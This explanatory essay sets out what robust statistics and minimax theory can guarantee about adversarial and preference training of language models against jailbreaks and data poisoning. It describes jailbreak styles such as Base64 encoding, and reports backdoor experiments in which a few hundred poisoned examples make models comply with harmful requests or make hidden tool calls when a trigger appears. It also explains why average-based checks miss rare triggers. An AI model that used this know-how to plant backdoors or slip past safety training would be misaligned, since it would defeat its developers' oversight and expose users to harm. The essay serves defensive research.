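# What robust statistics and minimax theory guarantee about adversarial training for safe behavior

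## What is being guaranteed, and against what?

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model behave well on inputs chosen to make it fail. The developer searches for such inputs, or for internal states of the model that have the same effect, trains the model to respond correctly to them, and then searches again. Much of the early work concerned image classifiers, but developers of large language models now use the method to make refusals of dangerous requests more reliable. Two older branches of mathematics are relevant to how much to trust the result. Robust statistics is the study of what can still be learned when part of the data is wrong, and minimax theory is the study of how to choose when an opponent will pick the worst case. The theorems in both fields rest on assumptions that a language model may not satisfy.

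A language model learns from a large body of text, some of which explains how to run a phishing scam or make a weapon. Developers therefore add refusal training, in which they show the model harmful requests paired with refusals or reward it for declining. Refusal is usually one of several safeguards. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report, also lists filters on a model's inputs and outputs.

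A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give a harmful answer its developer trained it not to give. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks, divides handwritten jailbreaks into two groups. Some create a conflict between following instructions and the model's safety training, for instance by telling the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. Others put the request into a form that the model understands but its safety training probably didn't cover, such as Base64 (a way of writing data as plain characters) or a less common language. Attackers also use programs to search for effective strings of text.

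Red-teaming is an organized attempt to find such failures before an attacker does. People do it by hand, and developers also automate it by having one model generate attacks, the target model answer them, and a judge decide whether each answer is harmful. Adversarial training changes the model in response to the failures found.

The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is a little misleading, because the rate counts requests and not attempts. If an attacker may try K times on a request, and each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and 392 tries, that chance is 98%. The figure of 392 comes from a published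 comparison in which one attack scored 89% with 392 sampled answers per request and its rival scored 31% with one. Because the two attacks had different numbers of tries, the gap between their scores cannot show which is better.

A guarantee is useful because measurement covers only the attacks somebody has thought of. Modern cryptography often relies on methods with formal security proofs, but Vassilev and colleagues note that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and that developers mostly adopt defenses because they appear to work. A defense adopted for that reason can fail when someone discovers a new attack.

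### Two opponents

People use "robust" for protection against two different kinds of attack. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts part of the training data, while in evasion, the attacker chooses only the inputs to the finished model.

Suppose a developer collects 10,000 examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, some of them from contractors and public websites. A poisoner plants 100 examples among them in which the answer complies with the request, and may have no contact with the model after that. An evader has not altered any of the examples and can only send prompts through a chat window, as many times as the developer allows. The natural limit on the poisoner is a share of the data, here 1%, and the natural limit on the evader is a list of permitted changes to a prompt.

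Poisoning and evasion are easy to confuse, partly because adversarial training itself puts hostile prompts into the training data. The developer adds these prompts with correct answers, which does not in itself stop someone else from adding examples with wrong answers. Even a perfect defense against poisoning would not stop evasion, because it would only produce the model that clean data would have produced, and attackers can jailbreak models trained on clean data too.

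Some attacks need both kinds of access. In a backdoor attack, the opponent plants training examples that teach the model to misbehave when a particular trigger appears, and later puts that trigger into a prompt. *Certified Robust Neural Networks* (2023) covers poisoning and evasion in one formal setting. The learner draws n examples, an opponent may wholly corrupt up to a fixed fraction of them, and the test inputs then undergo changes from a stated set. The learner aims for a small average loss on the changed test inputs. A finite sample differs from its population even without an opponent, and the paper treats this difference as a further source of error.

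Robust statistics began with bad data. Its standard description is the contamination model, which assumes that examples come from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ.

Here P is the distribution the developer wants to learn from, Q is any distribution, and ε is the contaminated share. Each example comes from P with probability 1 − ε and from Q with probability ε, and nothing marks its source. Suppose ε is 1%, 2% of the answers under P comply with a harmful request because of honest labeling mistakes, and all the answers under Q comply. The developer then sees compliance in 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 100%, or about 3%, of the examples. A guarantee under this model has to hold for every possible Q, including one that an opponent designed with full knowledge of the training method.

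Early work on robust statistics was concerned more with error than with malice, specifically a few gross mistakes among measurements that otherwise followed a bell curve. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits Peter Huber's first paper on the subject with founding the field, because it gave the first general mathematical definitions of an approximately valid model of the data. Huber also worked out which estimators of a distribution's center are least affected by contamination. Since the contaminating distribution Q is arbitrary, the same mathematics applies whether the bad examples come from a tired annotator or a saboteur.

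### Wald's minimax criterion

The mathematics of the evader goes back to Abraham Wald, the founder of statistical decision theory. According to *Abraham Wald* (Schneeweiss, 2005), an article Wald published in 1939 already contained the ideas of loss, risk and minimax solution, though not always under those names. A loss is a number that measures how bad a decision turns out to be. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949), it depends on the decision and on the true distribution of the data, which the statistician does not know. The risk of a decision rule is its average loss under a given distribution. Wald's minimax criterion is to choose the rule whose highest risk, over all the distributions considered possible, is smallest.

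Take two candidate models and three kinds of harmful prompt. All the numbers are invented.

| Kind of prompt | Share of harmful prompts | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 80% | 1% | 6% |
| Request inside a role-play | 15% | 2% | 8% |
| Request written in Base64 | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Average, weighted by share | | 2.6% | 6.5% |
| Worst case | | 30% | 10% |

On average, model A fails less than half as often as model B. But model B is the minimax choice because its failure rate in its worst row is 10%, compared with 30% for model A.

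The argument for ignoring the second column is that attackers control it. An attacker who learns of model A's weakness will send only Base64 prompts. Even a smaller shift would favor model B, which has the better average once Base64 makes up a little over a fifth of harmful prompts, if the other two kinds keep their proportions. Wald considered weighting each possibility by the statistician's prior belief in it, but doubted that anyone could construct such weights in a meaningful way. Choosing weights is even harder for a released model, because attackers can change the mix of prompts in response to the developer's choice.

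The order of moves also matters. The developer chooses first, and the opponent responds knowing that choice. This is roughly the position of a company that releases a model, which people then try to jailbreak.

### Robust risk

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, applied this way of thinking to neural networks, and cite Wald as its origin. The quantity they proposed to minimize is the robust risk:

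ρ(θ) = E [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where the average E runs over examples (x, y) from a distribution D, and the maximum runs over changes δ in a set S.

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each example is drawn from a distribution D and consists of an input x and its correct response y. The opponent adds a change δ to the input, chosen from the uncertainty set S of all permitted changes. L is the loss when a model with parameters θ receives the changed input and the correct response is still y. For each example, we find the change in S that causes the highest loss, then average those losses over the examples. For images, S often allows a small change to every pixel. For a language model, x + δ must mean the request after some permitted rewriting, such as a translation or an added string of characters, because prompts can't be added numerically as pixel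 values can.

Adversarial training looks for the θ that minimizes ρ(θ). The inner maximization attacks the model by searching for the worst change to each example, and the outer minimization trains the model. The formula defines this problem regardless of how well anyone can solve it.

The opponent in this formula is stronger than the one in the table, who picked a single kind of prompt for all requests. Consider four harmful requests, and score each answer 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. The model refuses all four when they are asked plainly. It gives a harmful answer to the first only inside a role-play, to the second only in Base64, and to the other two never. An opponent who must use the same disguise for every request succeeds on one in four with either disguise. Under the robust risk, the opponent can choose a disguise for each request and succeeds on two of the four, so the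 risk is one half.

However, the outer part of the formula is still an average over requests. With the same scoring, a robust risk of 2% is compatible with a model that fails every time on 2% of requests, and an attacker may want only one of those. We can say with Mądry and colleagues that the model is perfectly robust to the attacks in the set only when the robust risk is zero or very nearly zero.

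If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt and the judge makes no mistakes, the success rate of an attack that stays within S is at most the robust risk. It is lower if the attack's search misses the worst change for some requests.

### Four things a guarantee must state

A claim that some method guarantees safe behavior has no definite content until one knows the following.

1. The uncertainty set. Add a fourth row to the table, for requests spread over a long conversation, and let model A fail on 35% of them and model B on 60%. The minimax choice switches to model A, although neither model has changed. For poisoning, the set consists of every mixture with a given ε. For evasion it has to be a list of rewritings or a measure of distance, and no obvious distance puts a role-play, a cipher and a translation all close to the original request. A guarantee is silent about whatever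 lies outside the set.

2. The loss. The loss that training minimizes, the verdict of a judge and actual harm are three different quantities. If a judge flags a share h of truly harmful answers and a share f of harmless ones, and the true success rate is p, the expected measured rate is hp + f(1 − p). Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with a true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates come out at 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge has h = 76% and f = 16% on the first system, and h = 90% and f = 30% on the second. The choice of requests matters too: the same authors found a published set of "harmful" prompts that included a question about tips for using adult dating apps. And a loss that counts only harmful answers gives a perfect score to a model that refuses everything.

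3. Whether the bound holds for the training examples or for the whole population. The average in the robust risk runs over every request that might arrive, while a developer can compute it only over the examples in hand. A model could refuse every permitted rewriting of 5,000 training requests and comply with the 5,001st. *Certified Robust Neural Networks* criticizes earlier work for assuming that the sample and the population are close, and so neglecting the error between them.

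4. Whether anyone can carry out the required computation. Wald proved that minimax solutions exist under rather weak conditions, but a proof of existence need not come with a practical way to find one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads), there are about 10^94 possible strings of 20 tokens to append to a single request, so nobody can check them all. Even for images, Mądry and colleagues had no proof that their search found the worst change. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and got similar losses every time, which is good evidence, but they acknowledged that isolated and much worse changes could still exist. If a theorem assumes the exact maximum and the developer has only the best attack found so far, the theorem does not yet apply to the trained model.

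## How far can corrupted training data move what a model learns?

The theory of poisoning is more complete than that of evasion, and it is easiest to follow when there is only one number to learn. Let the clean distribution P in the contamination model be a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation 1 and an unknown center. In *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted 1992), Huber asked how well anyone can estimate the center. Recent theorems about the preference data used to train language models have much the same structure as his answer.

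### The mean and the median

The measurements 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 have a mean of 3.4 and a median, or middle value, of 3. If someone types 500 instead of 5, the mean rises to 102.4 and the median stays at 3.

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of corrupted data that can push the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. For the mean of n numbers it is 1/n, because one bad value is enough. For the median it is about one half. Loh (2023) notes in the lecture slides *Robust statistics* that no estimator that shifts along with the data can have a higher breakdown point. Loh also calls the breakdown point a very rough notion, and a smaller share of corrupted data can still make an estimate badly wrong.

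For smaller amounts of contamination, the influence function measures the rate at which an estimate moves when someone adds a tiny share of data at a given value x. For the mean, this rate is the distance from x to the true mean, which has no upper limit. For the median of our Gaussian data, the rate is about 1.25 no matter how far away x is, so 1% contamination moves the median by at most about 0.0125 standard deviations. Loh quotes a rule of thumb from a textbook by Hampel and co-authors that this straight-line calculation is accurate up to about a quarter of the breakdown point, which for the median means 12.5% contamination.

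On clean Gaussian data, however, the median needs about 57% more observations than the mean to reach the same accuracy. Huber's estimators are a compromise between the two. An observation's influence on the estimate grows with its distance up to some cutoff, as with the mean, and stays constant beyond it, as with the median. With the right cutoff, the estimator minimizes the worst-case variance over all symmetric contaminations of share ε, which makes it minimax in Wald's sense. Symmetric contamination adds noise without shifting the center. If the opponent can put all the bad data on one side, the shift becomes the main concern, and Loh shows that the median then has the smallest worst-case error.

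Deleting the outliers and taking the mean of the rest can fail. Loh notes that outliers can be hard to recognize without a robust estimate to compare them with, and that several together can hide one another. A more fundamental problem is that the most damaging contamination need not contain any outliers.

### Why some error is unavoidable

Suppose a developer knows that the contaminated fraction ε is 1% and finds that 2.98% of the answers in a huge dataset comply with a harmful request. The compliance rate among clean answers could be 2%, if all the contaminated answers comply, or 3.01%, if they all refuse. Both cases produce the same data, so no statistical method can tell them apart, even with more data of the same kind.

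The gap between the two clean rates is ε/(1 − ε), and the same limit applies in general. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, base their lower bound on the fact that contamination can make two clean distributions look identical if their total variation distance is at most ε/(1 − ε).

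To see how, let p₀ and p₁ be the densities of two clean distributions exactly that far apart. If the truth is p₀, the opponent adds points only where p₁ is higher than p₀, in proportion to the difference. If the truth is p₁, the opponent does the reverse. Either way, the observed density is

(1 − ε) max(p₀, p₁).

The area under max(p₀, p₁) is 1 plus the total variation distance. This sum equals 1/(1 − ε), so the observed density has a total area of 1, as any density must.

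If the two clean distributions are Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and centers 0 and m, their total variation distance is 2Φ(m/2) − 1, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below z. Setting this distance equal to the limit, which is 0.05/0.95 = 0.0526 when ε is 5%, gives m = 0.132. An estimator that receives the same data in both cases must give the same answer in both. The midpoint, 0.066, is off by 0.066 standard deviations whichever center is the true one, and any other answer is further off in one of the two cases.

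The median achieves this bound when data are unlimited. Its error is largest when all the contamination lies on one side, which moves the median to the point b where (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2. For ε = 5%, b is again 0.066. The same formula gives the unavoidable error for other values of ε.

| Contaminated share ε | Unavoidable error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 |
| 5% | 0.066 |
| 10% | 0.14 |
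| 20% | 0.32 |
| 40% | 0.97 |

In the 5% example, the points the opponent adds to the Gaussian centered at 0 lie on average about 1.3 standard deviations above 0. A reviewer who looked at them one by one would have no good reason to remove them.

A finite sample also adds sampling error. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) shows that the median's squared error is of order 1/n + ε² for n observations with standard deviation 1, when the contaminated fraction ε is below one fifth. The mean of 230 clean observations has a typical error of about 0.066, which is roughly how far 5% contamination can move the median. At that level of contamination, collecting far more than a few hundred observations of the same quality would reduce the error little.

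In Huber's model, the attacker chooses the distribution Q but not which examples to replace. A real attacker may read the dataset first and replace the most useful examples, which can only make estimation harder. *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019) shows that the lower bounds under Huber's model also hold against such attackers when the task is to estimate the probabilities of a finite list of outcomes.

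### Many dimensions at once

A language model has billions of parameters, so the one-dimensional case is only a start. Let each observation be a list of d numbers, with clean data that are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in every direction. Chen and colleagues proved that the best achievable error, measured as the distance from the estimated center to the true one, is of order

√(d/n) + ε.

The first term is ordinary sampling error, which grows with the number of dimensions d, and the second is the error caused by contamination, which doesn't grow with d.

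Taking the median of each coordinate does not achieve this. If ε is 5%, an opponent who places the bad points far out in every coordinate can shift each of the d medians by 0.066. When d is 10,000, the total shift is 0.066 × √10,000 = 6.6. Chen and colleagues showed that Tukey's median achieves the optimal rate if ε is below one fifth. Every plane through a point splits the data in two, and the point's depth is the smallest share of data on either side of any such plane. Tukey's median is the point with the greatest depth. It is hard to compute when d is large because its definition involves every direction at once. Chen and colleagues used a similar idea to estimate covariances (how the coordinates vary together), and considered their estimators practical only up to about ten dimensions.

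In 2016 Ilias Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane and co-authors found nearly optimal algorithms whose running time grows only polynomially with n and d. A small group of bad points can move the mean a long way only by lying far out in a shared direction, which increases the variance in that direction. Their filtering algorithm finds the direction with the largest variance. If that variance is larger than clean data should show, the algorithm removes points that lie far out in that direction and repeats the process. For Gaussian data with a known covariance, the remaining error is of order ε√log(1/ε), given enough data. The extra factor √log(1/ε) is about 1.7 at ε = 5%.

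The algorithm relies on knowing how clean data should vary. If we know only that the clean data's variance is at most 1 in every direction, the best possible error rises to order √ε, or about 0.22 at ε = 5%. This is because a genuine 5% minority could lie about 4.5 standard deviations from everyone else without breaking the variance limit, and no algorithm could distinguish it from a planted group. Developers of language models are in a worse position, because nobody can specify in advance how clean examples of refusals should vary.

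### Corrupted preferences

Developers often train language models on comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The theory of both methods usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the annotator prefers an answer with reward r₁ to one with reward r₂ with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

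Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026; first version 2024) describe their methods in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* as the first provable ones for RLHF with corrupted data. They assume an attacker who inspects N comparisons and can change both the answers and the annotators' choices in up to εN of them. The learner fits a reward to the fraction 1 − ε of the comparisons that the reward explains best. When the data are not informative enough to determine the reward, the learner builds a set of plausible rewards and looks for a policy (a rule for choosing answers) that does well even under an unfavorable reward from that set. The researchers bound the suboptimality gap, which is how far the learned policy's average reward falls short of a target policy's.

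The bounds depend on coverage, which is how much information the comparisons give about the differences that matter between answers. If no comparison pairs a refusal with a partial answer, the data contain no direct evidence of which one people prefer. Under uniform coverage, where the comparisons vary in every direction of the feature space, the gap grows almost in proportion to ε. Mandal and colleagues also consider two weaker conditions, which concern only the directions relevant to the target policy. The gap is of order ε^(1/4) under one and √ε under the other. For ε = 1%, the three rates are roughly 0.01, 0.32 and 0.1, ignoring constants.

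But the constants can be large. The √ε bound contains a factor of d^(3/2), where d is the number of features that describe an answer. With 100 features, single-step answers and every other constant set to 1, the bound at ε = 1% is 100. The paper's assumptions already limit rewards to between −10 and 10, so the gap can't exceed 20 even without the bound. The theorems also require rewards that are linear in known features, and the paper's experiments use only a simulated grid world, not language models.

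Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) obtained better rates in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* for the case where an attacker can change only the annotators' choices. Their gap is of order √ε in general, whereas Mandal and colleagues had ε^(1/4) under the same kind of coverage. Under uniform coverage, their gap is of order ε. They also pointed out that an earlier version of Mandal and colleagues' proof had missed a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The 2026 revision contains an exponential factor.

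This factor arises because corruption can more easily hide the exact size of a reward gap when the gap is large. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators choose the better answer 99.3% of the time if its reward is higher by 5, and 99.8% of the time if its reward is higher by 6. An attacker who controls about 0.4% of the labels on such comparisons can make the two cases look the same, so the indistinguishability argument applies again. This could matter for dangerous requests, where a refusal should beat a harmful answer by a wide margin.

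Zhou and colleagues also found that RLHF with a pessimistic choice of reward needs data that cover the target policy, while the guarantee for standard DPO needs data that cover every policy the model could learn, which is usually a much stronger requirement.

*Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) gives the newest improvement, for the case where a share ε of the labels comes from an arbitrary distribution, as in Huber's model. It reduces the corruption term in the bound from √ε to ε for general classes of policies, without requiring linear rewards or uniform coverage. Apart from the factor for coverage and reward range, no method can improve on this rate. That factor includes e^(2R), where R is the largest reward, and e^(2R) is about 22,000 when R = 5. The result also applies to a squared-error loss. The paper leaves open whether a similar result holds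 for the logarithmic loss that DPO normally uses, because that loss has no upper limit.

### Making a wrong label count for nothing

Another approach limits how strongly any one comparison can influence the model. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) give every comparison a correction term that can account for a wrong label, and add a penalty that keeps most of the corrections at zero. When a label is very implausible under the current reward model, the correction caps that comparison's influence at a constant, which is essentially Huber's cutoff. They proved that the method recovers the true reward if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset. If corrupted labels remain a fixed share of the data, their bound on the error does not shrink to zero.

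Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, argue for a loss with the redescending property, under which a wrong label's influence falls to zero as the label becomes more extreme, rather than merely being capped. Neither the mean nor the median has this property, because a distant point's influence on the mean keeps growing with distance, while its influence on the median stays constant.

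In DPO, each comparison has a margin g, which is positive if training has made the marked winner more likely relative to the loser than it was under the starting model, and negative if training has made it less likely. The loss is −log σ(g), so each comparison's gradient is weighted by σ(−g). If a flipped label contradicts everything else the model has learned, g is very negative and the weight is close to its maximum of 1. Fujisawa and colleagues calculated the influence functions of DPO and four variants (IPO, C-DPO, R-DPO and Dr. DPO) and proved that none of them is redescending. Earlier work claimed that R-DPO and Dr. DPO are provably robust, but the proofs only bound the error, and the bounds get worse as ε grows.

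Their alternative, Hölder-DPO, minimizes

−(1 + γ) × average of σ(g)^γ + γ × average of σ(g)^(1+γ),

where γ is a positive number that the developer chooses. In the influence function, a flipped comparison now has the weight σ(g)^γ σ(−g), apart from a constant. The extra factor is close to zero when the model finds the label implausible.

| Margin g | Weight in DPO | Weight in Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 |
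|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.00004 |

The influence function describes only the first-order effect of a small amount of contamination. To handle larger amounts, and to estimate ε from the data, Fujisawa and colleagues add a tail-contamination assumption. It requires that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the clean preferences exactly, and that models near that setting give flipped labels a probability near zero. The second part is reasonable for clear-cut comparisons but not for close ones. If annotators prefer one answer 60% of the time, a model that matches them gives the flipped label a probability of 40%. Even with γ = 2, the relevant quantity is 0.4² = 0.16, which is not near zero.

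In the experiments, the researchers trained GPT2-large to write positive film reviews after randomly flipping up to 40% of the labels. Hölder-DPO earned a higher average reward than every alternative at each level of flipping. With 40% flipped and the default γ = 2, about 93% of the comparisons it identified as mislabeled really were, but it estimated the flipped share at only 24%. Setting γ to 6 raised that estimate to 41% but lowered the share of correct identifications to 83%.

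The researchers also trained two larger models on multilingual conversations with 40% of the labels flipped, and had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset.

| Training method | Win rate, Ministral-8B | Win rate, NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| R-DPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

These are useful gains, though random flipping is a mild attack. Even with 40% of the labels flipped at random, a clearly better answer still wins most of its comparisons. An attacker who flipped the same number of labels could concentrate on one subject and flip every label there.

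Fujisawa and colleagues applied Hölder-DPO to Anthropic's HH dataset, a widely used collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, and estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong. Removing the suspect comparisons improved every training method they tried, and ordinary DPO on the cleaned data performed better than Hölder-DPO on the original data. In many of the removed comparisons, both answers provided information in response to a prompt that a model should refuse, so neither was a good example to learn from.

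A loss that downweights implausible labels can also downweight correct ones. Suppose most prompts about household chemicals in a dataset are harmless, and annotators prefer helpful answers to them. A few similarly worded prompts are disguised requests for a poison, and annotators rightly prefer refusals. If training on the majority gives these few comparisons a very negative margin, Hölder-DPO will give them almost no weight. Adversarial training depends on such unusual examples, so a developer who combined the two methods would need to check that they still influenced training.

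### What the bounds control

The theorems limit different quantities, and none of them directly limits the attack success rate.

| Work | What the opponent changes | What the theorem controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | A share of the data, through an arbitrary Q | Distance between estimated and true parameters |
| Bukharin and colleagues | Some preference labels | Squared reward error, weighted by the comparisons in the dataset |
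| Mandal and colleagues | Answers and labels | Shortfall in average reward |
| Zhou and colleagues | Labels, after inspecting the data | Shortfall in average reward |
| Weng and colleagues | Labels, through an arbitrary distribution | Shortfall in average reward |
| Fujisawa and colleagues | Labels, by flipping them | First-order change in the parameters |

Average reward is calculated over the prompts users are expected to send, so, as with robust risk, a model can fail completely on a few prompts while its average falls only slightly short. The reward error that Bukharin and colleagues bound has a similar limitation, because answers that appear in none of the comparisons don't count toward it.

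A bound on parameters can be stronger. In the linear setting of Zhou and colleagues, features have a length of at most 1, so an error of 0.01 in the parameters means an error of at most 0.01 in the reward of any answer to any prompt, however rare. But they prove such a bound only under uniform coverage, which requires the comparisons to contain information about every direction in which rare prompts differ from common ones. An attacker who plants a hidden trigger relies on the clean data lacking this information.

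## Do contamination bounds cover behavior that appears only on rare prompts?

Most contamination bounds limit an average over prompts. A backdoor's trigger, such as an odd phrase, can be so rare that the behavior it causes adds almost nothing to that average.

Let p be the probability that a prompt contains the trigger. A theorem that guarantees an average failure rate of at most δ allows a failure rate of up to δ/p on these prompts, or 100% if p ≤ δ. If δ = 0.1%, for example, the model can fail on up to 1% of the prompts containing a trigger that appears in a tenth of the traffic, and on all of them if the trigger appears in only a thousandth. The theorem would need a δ below one in a billion to rule out total failure on a trigger that appears once in a billion prompts.

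### When the data cannot identify the correct behavior

A better bound would not always help, because the data may not contain the answer. Suppose a share ε of the examples is contaminated, the trigger appears in clean examples with probability p, and the clean examples that contain it all show a refusal. These examples make up (1 − ε)p of the whole dataset. The attacker can add just as many examples in which the model complies if

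ε ≥ (1 − ε)p.

The developer then sees two equal groups of examples with the trigger, one refusing and one complying. The data would look the same if compliance were correct and the attacker had added the refusals, so a rule that gets the trigger right in one case gets it wrong in the other. This is the indistinguishability argument behind Huber's bound, applied to a single event. The two clean distributions differ only on the trigger, so their total variation distance is p, and the condition above rearranges to p ≤ ε/(1 − ε).

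Suppose an attacker can corrupt a fraction ε = 0.00016% of the training examples, and the trigger appears in a fraction p = one in a billion of the clean ones. A trillion examples would then include about 1,000 clean examples with the trigger, and the attacker could add 1.6 million corrupt examples that also contain it. More than 99.9% of the examples with the trigger would be corrupt, so a learner that followed the majority would adopt the attacker's behavior. Yet the same ε can move the median of Gaussian data by only about 0.000002 standard deviations.

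| How often clean data contain the trigger | Largest possible corrupt share of the examples with the trigger, at ε = 0.00016% |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 14% |
| 1 in a million | 62% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.94% |

The derivation treats prompts with the trigger as a separate problem and assumes that other prompts provide no information about it. The contamination model leaves out a sensible assumption about how correct behavior generalizes, which is that adding an odd phrase to a prompt can't make it acceptable to explain how to build a weapon. A trained model's behavior may not fit that assumption either. Experiments are needed to determine how many poisoned examples it takes to teach a model an exception.

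### The number of poisoned examples

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The larger models were trained on more clean text, so 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens in a standard 600-million-parameter run but 0.00016% in the 13-billion-parameter run. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to poison the model and 100 were not.

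The experiment trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger, not to comply with harmful requests. The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. They counted an increase of 50 after the trigger as a successful attack, and 250 or 500 poisoned documents produced increases above 200. Gibberish was convenient because they could test for it during pretraining, before a model has learned to refuse requests. The experiment therefore shows that 250 poisoned documents can be enough to produce a simple, conspicuous behavior, but it doesn't show how many a subtler behavior would require.

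Their fine-tuning experiments are more relevant to refusal. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack success rate. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger and behaved normally on all those without it. In a test with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the hidden behavior was a switch from English to German. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

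*SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern for hidden tool calls, in which an AI agent secretly uses a piece of software. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced the behavior, even when poison made up nearly half the data. Runs with about 1,000 or more commonly did. No single threshold applies to every case. Souly and colleagues raised the threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo from 20 examples to 90 just by lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model.

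These results are consistent with the theorems. If an attacker plants m examples among n, then ε = m/n. With m fixed at 250, ε shrinks toward zero as n grows, and the bounds on average damage shrink with it. But the effect of the trigger depends on how m compares with np, the number of clean examples that contain the trigger. If nobody has written the trigger phrase before, np is zero however large n is.

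### Clean data can strengthen a hidden behavior

Extra clean data can make a hidden behavior much stronger, as it did in an experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026).

The researchers told one copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The resulting 5,000 poisoned examples contained no German. After they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these examples, it never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for users with other names or no name. A model fine-tuned on the mixture answered in German to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. The same number of training steps on the poisoned examples alone produced no German, so longer training does not explain the difference.

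With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers was 0% when all the data were clean, 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and 0% when all were poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with ridge regression, a way of fitting a linear model that penalizes large coefficients. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael), so these examples alone can't establish which of them goes with the trait. A network represents the task much more strongly than it represents a name, so a small coefficient on the task fits the data as well as a large one on the name. Because the penalty favors small coefficients, the regression attributes nearly all of the trait to the task. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so the trait doesn't appear in response to them. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which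 rules out the task as the explanation, so the regression attributes the trait to the name instead.

In the regression, the fraction of the trait that appears on ordinary questions with the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c are the strengths of the penalty on the task and on the trigger, with a much smaller than c. For illustration, Clarke and colleagues set a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and q = 1, L is then 3% without clean data, 63% with 5,000 clean examples and 76% with 100,000. With q = 0 it stays at 3%. In line with this, replacing the clean number lists with general instruction data brought the rate of German answers down to 0%.

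For a fixed total, L is highest when the poisoned fraction is about √q/(1 + √q), which is never more than half. A peak at 30% would correspond to q ≈ 0.18, though nobody has measured q independently. The formula also fails to fit some results. A second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the behavior from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data, which the regression rules out. When Qwen3-8B had only 500 poisoned examples, adding more and more clean data eventually weakened the behavior. The language-model experiments used two small models, and nearly all the experiments trained only a small set of added parameters.

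Dilution with clean data does reduce misbehavior that has no trigger. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of reckless financial advice, after which 19% to 25% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned (roughly, they expressed harmful intentions or gave harmful advice). Adding 30,000 clean examples reduced this to between 3% and 6%. In other runs, they attached a meaningless tag to 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice and added the same amount of clean data. Those models gave misaligned answers to at most 3.6% of prompts without the tag, but to about 40% of prompts with it. A developer who tested only prompts without the tag would conclude that dilution had solved the problem in both cases.

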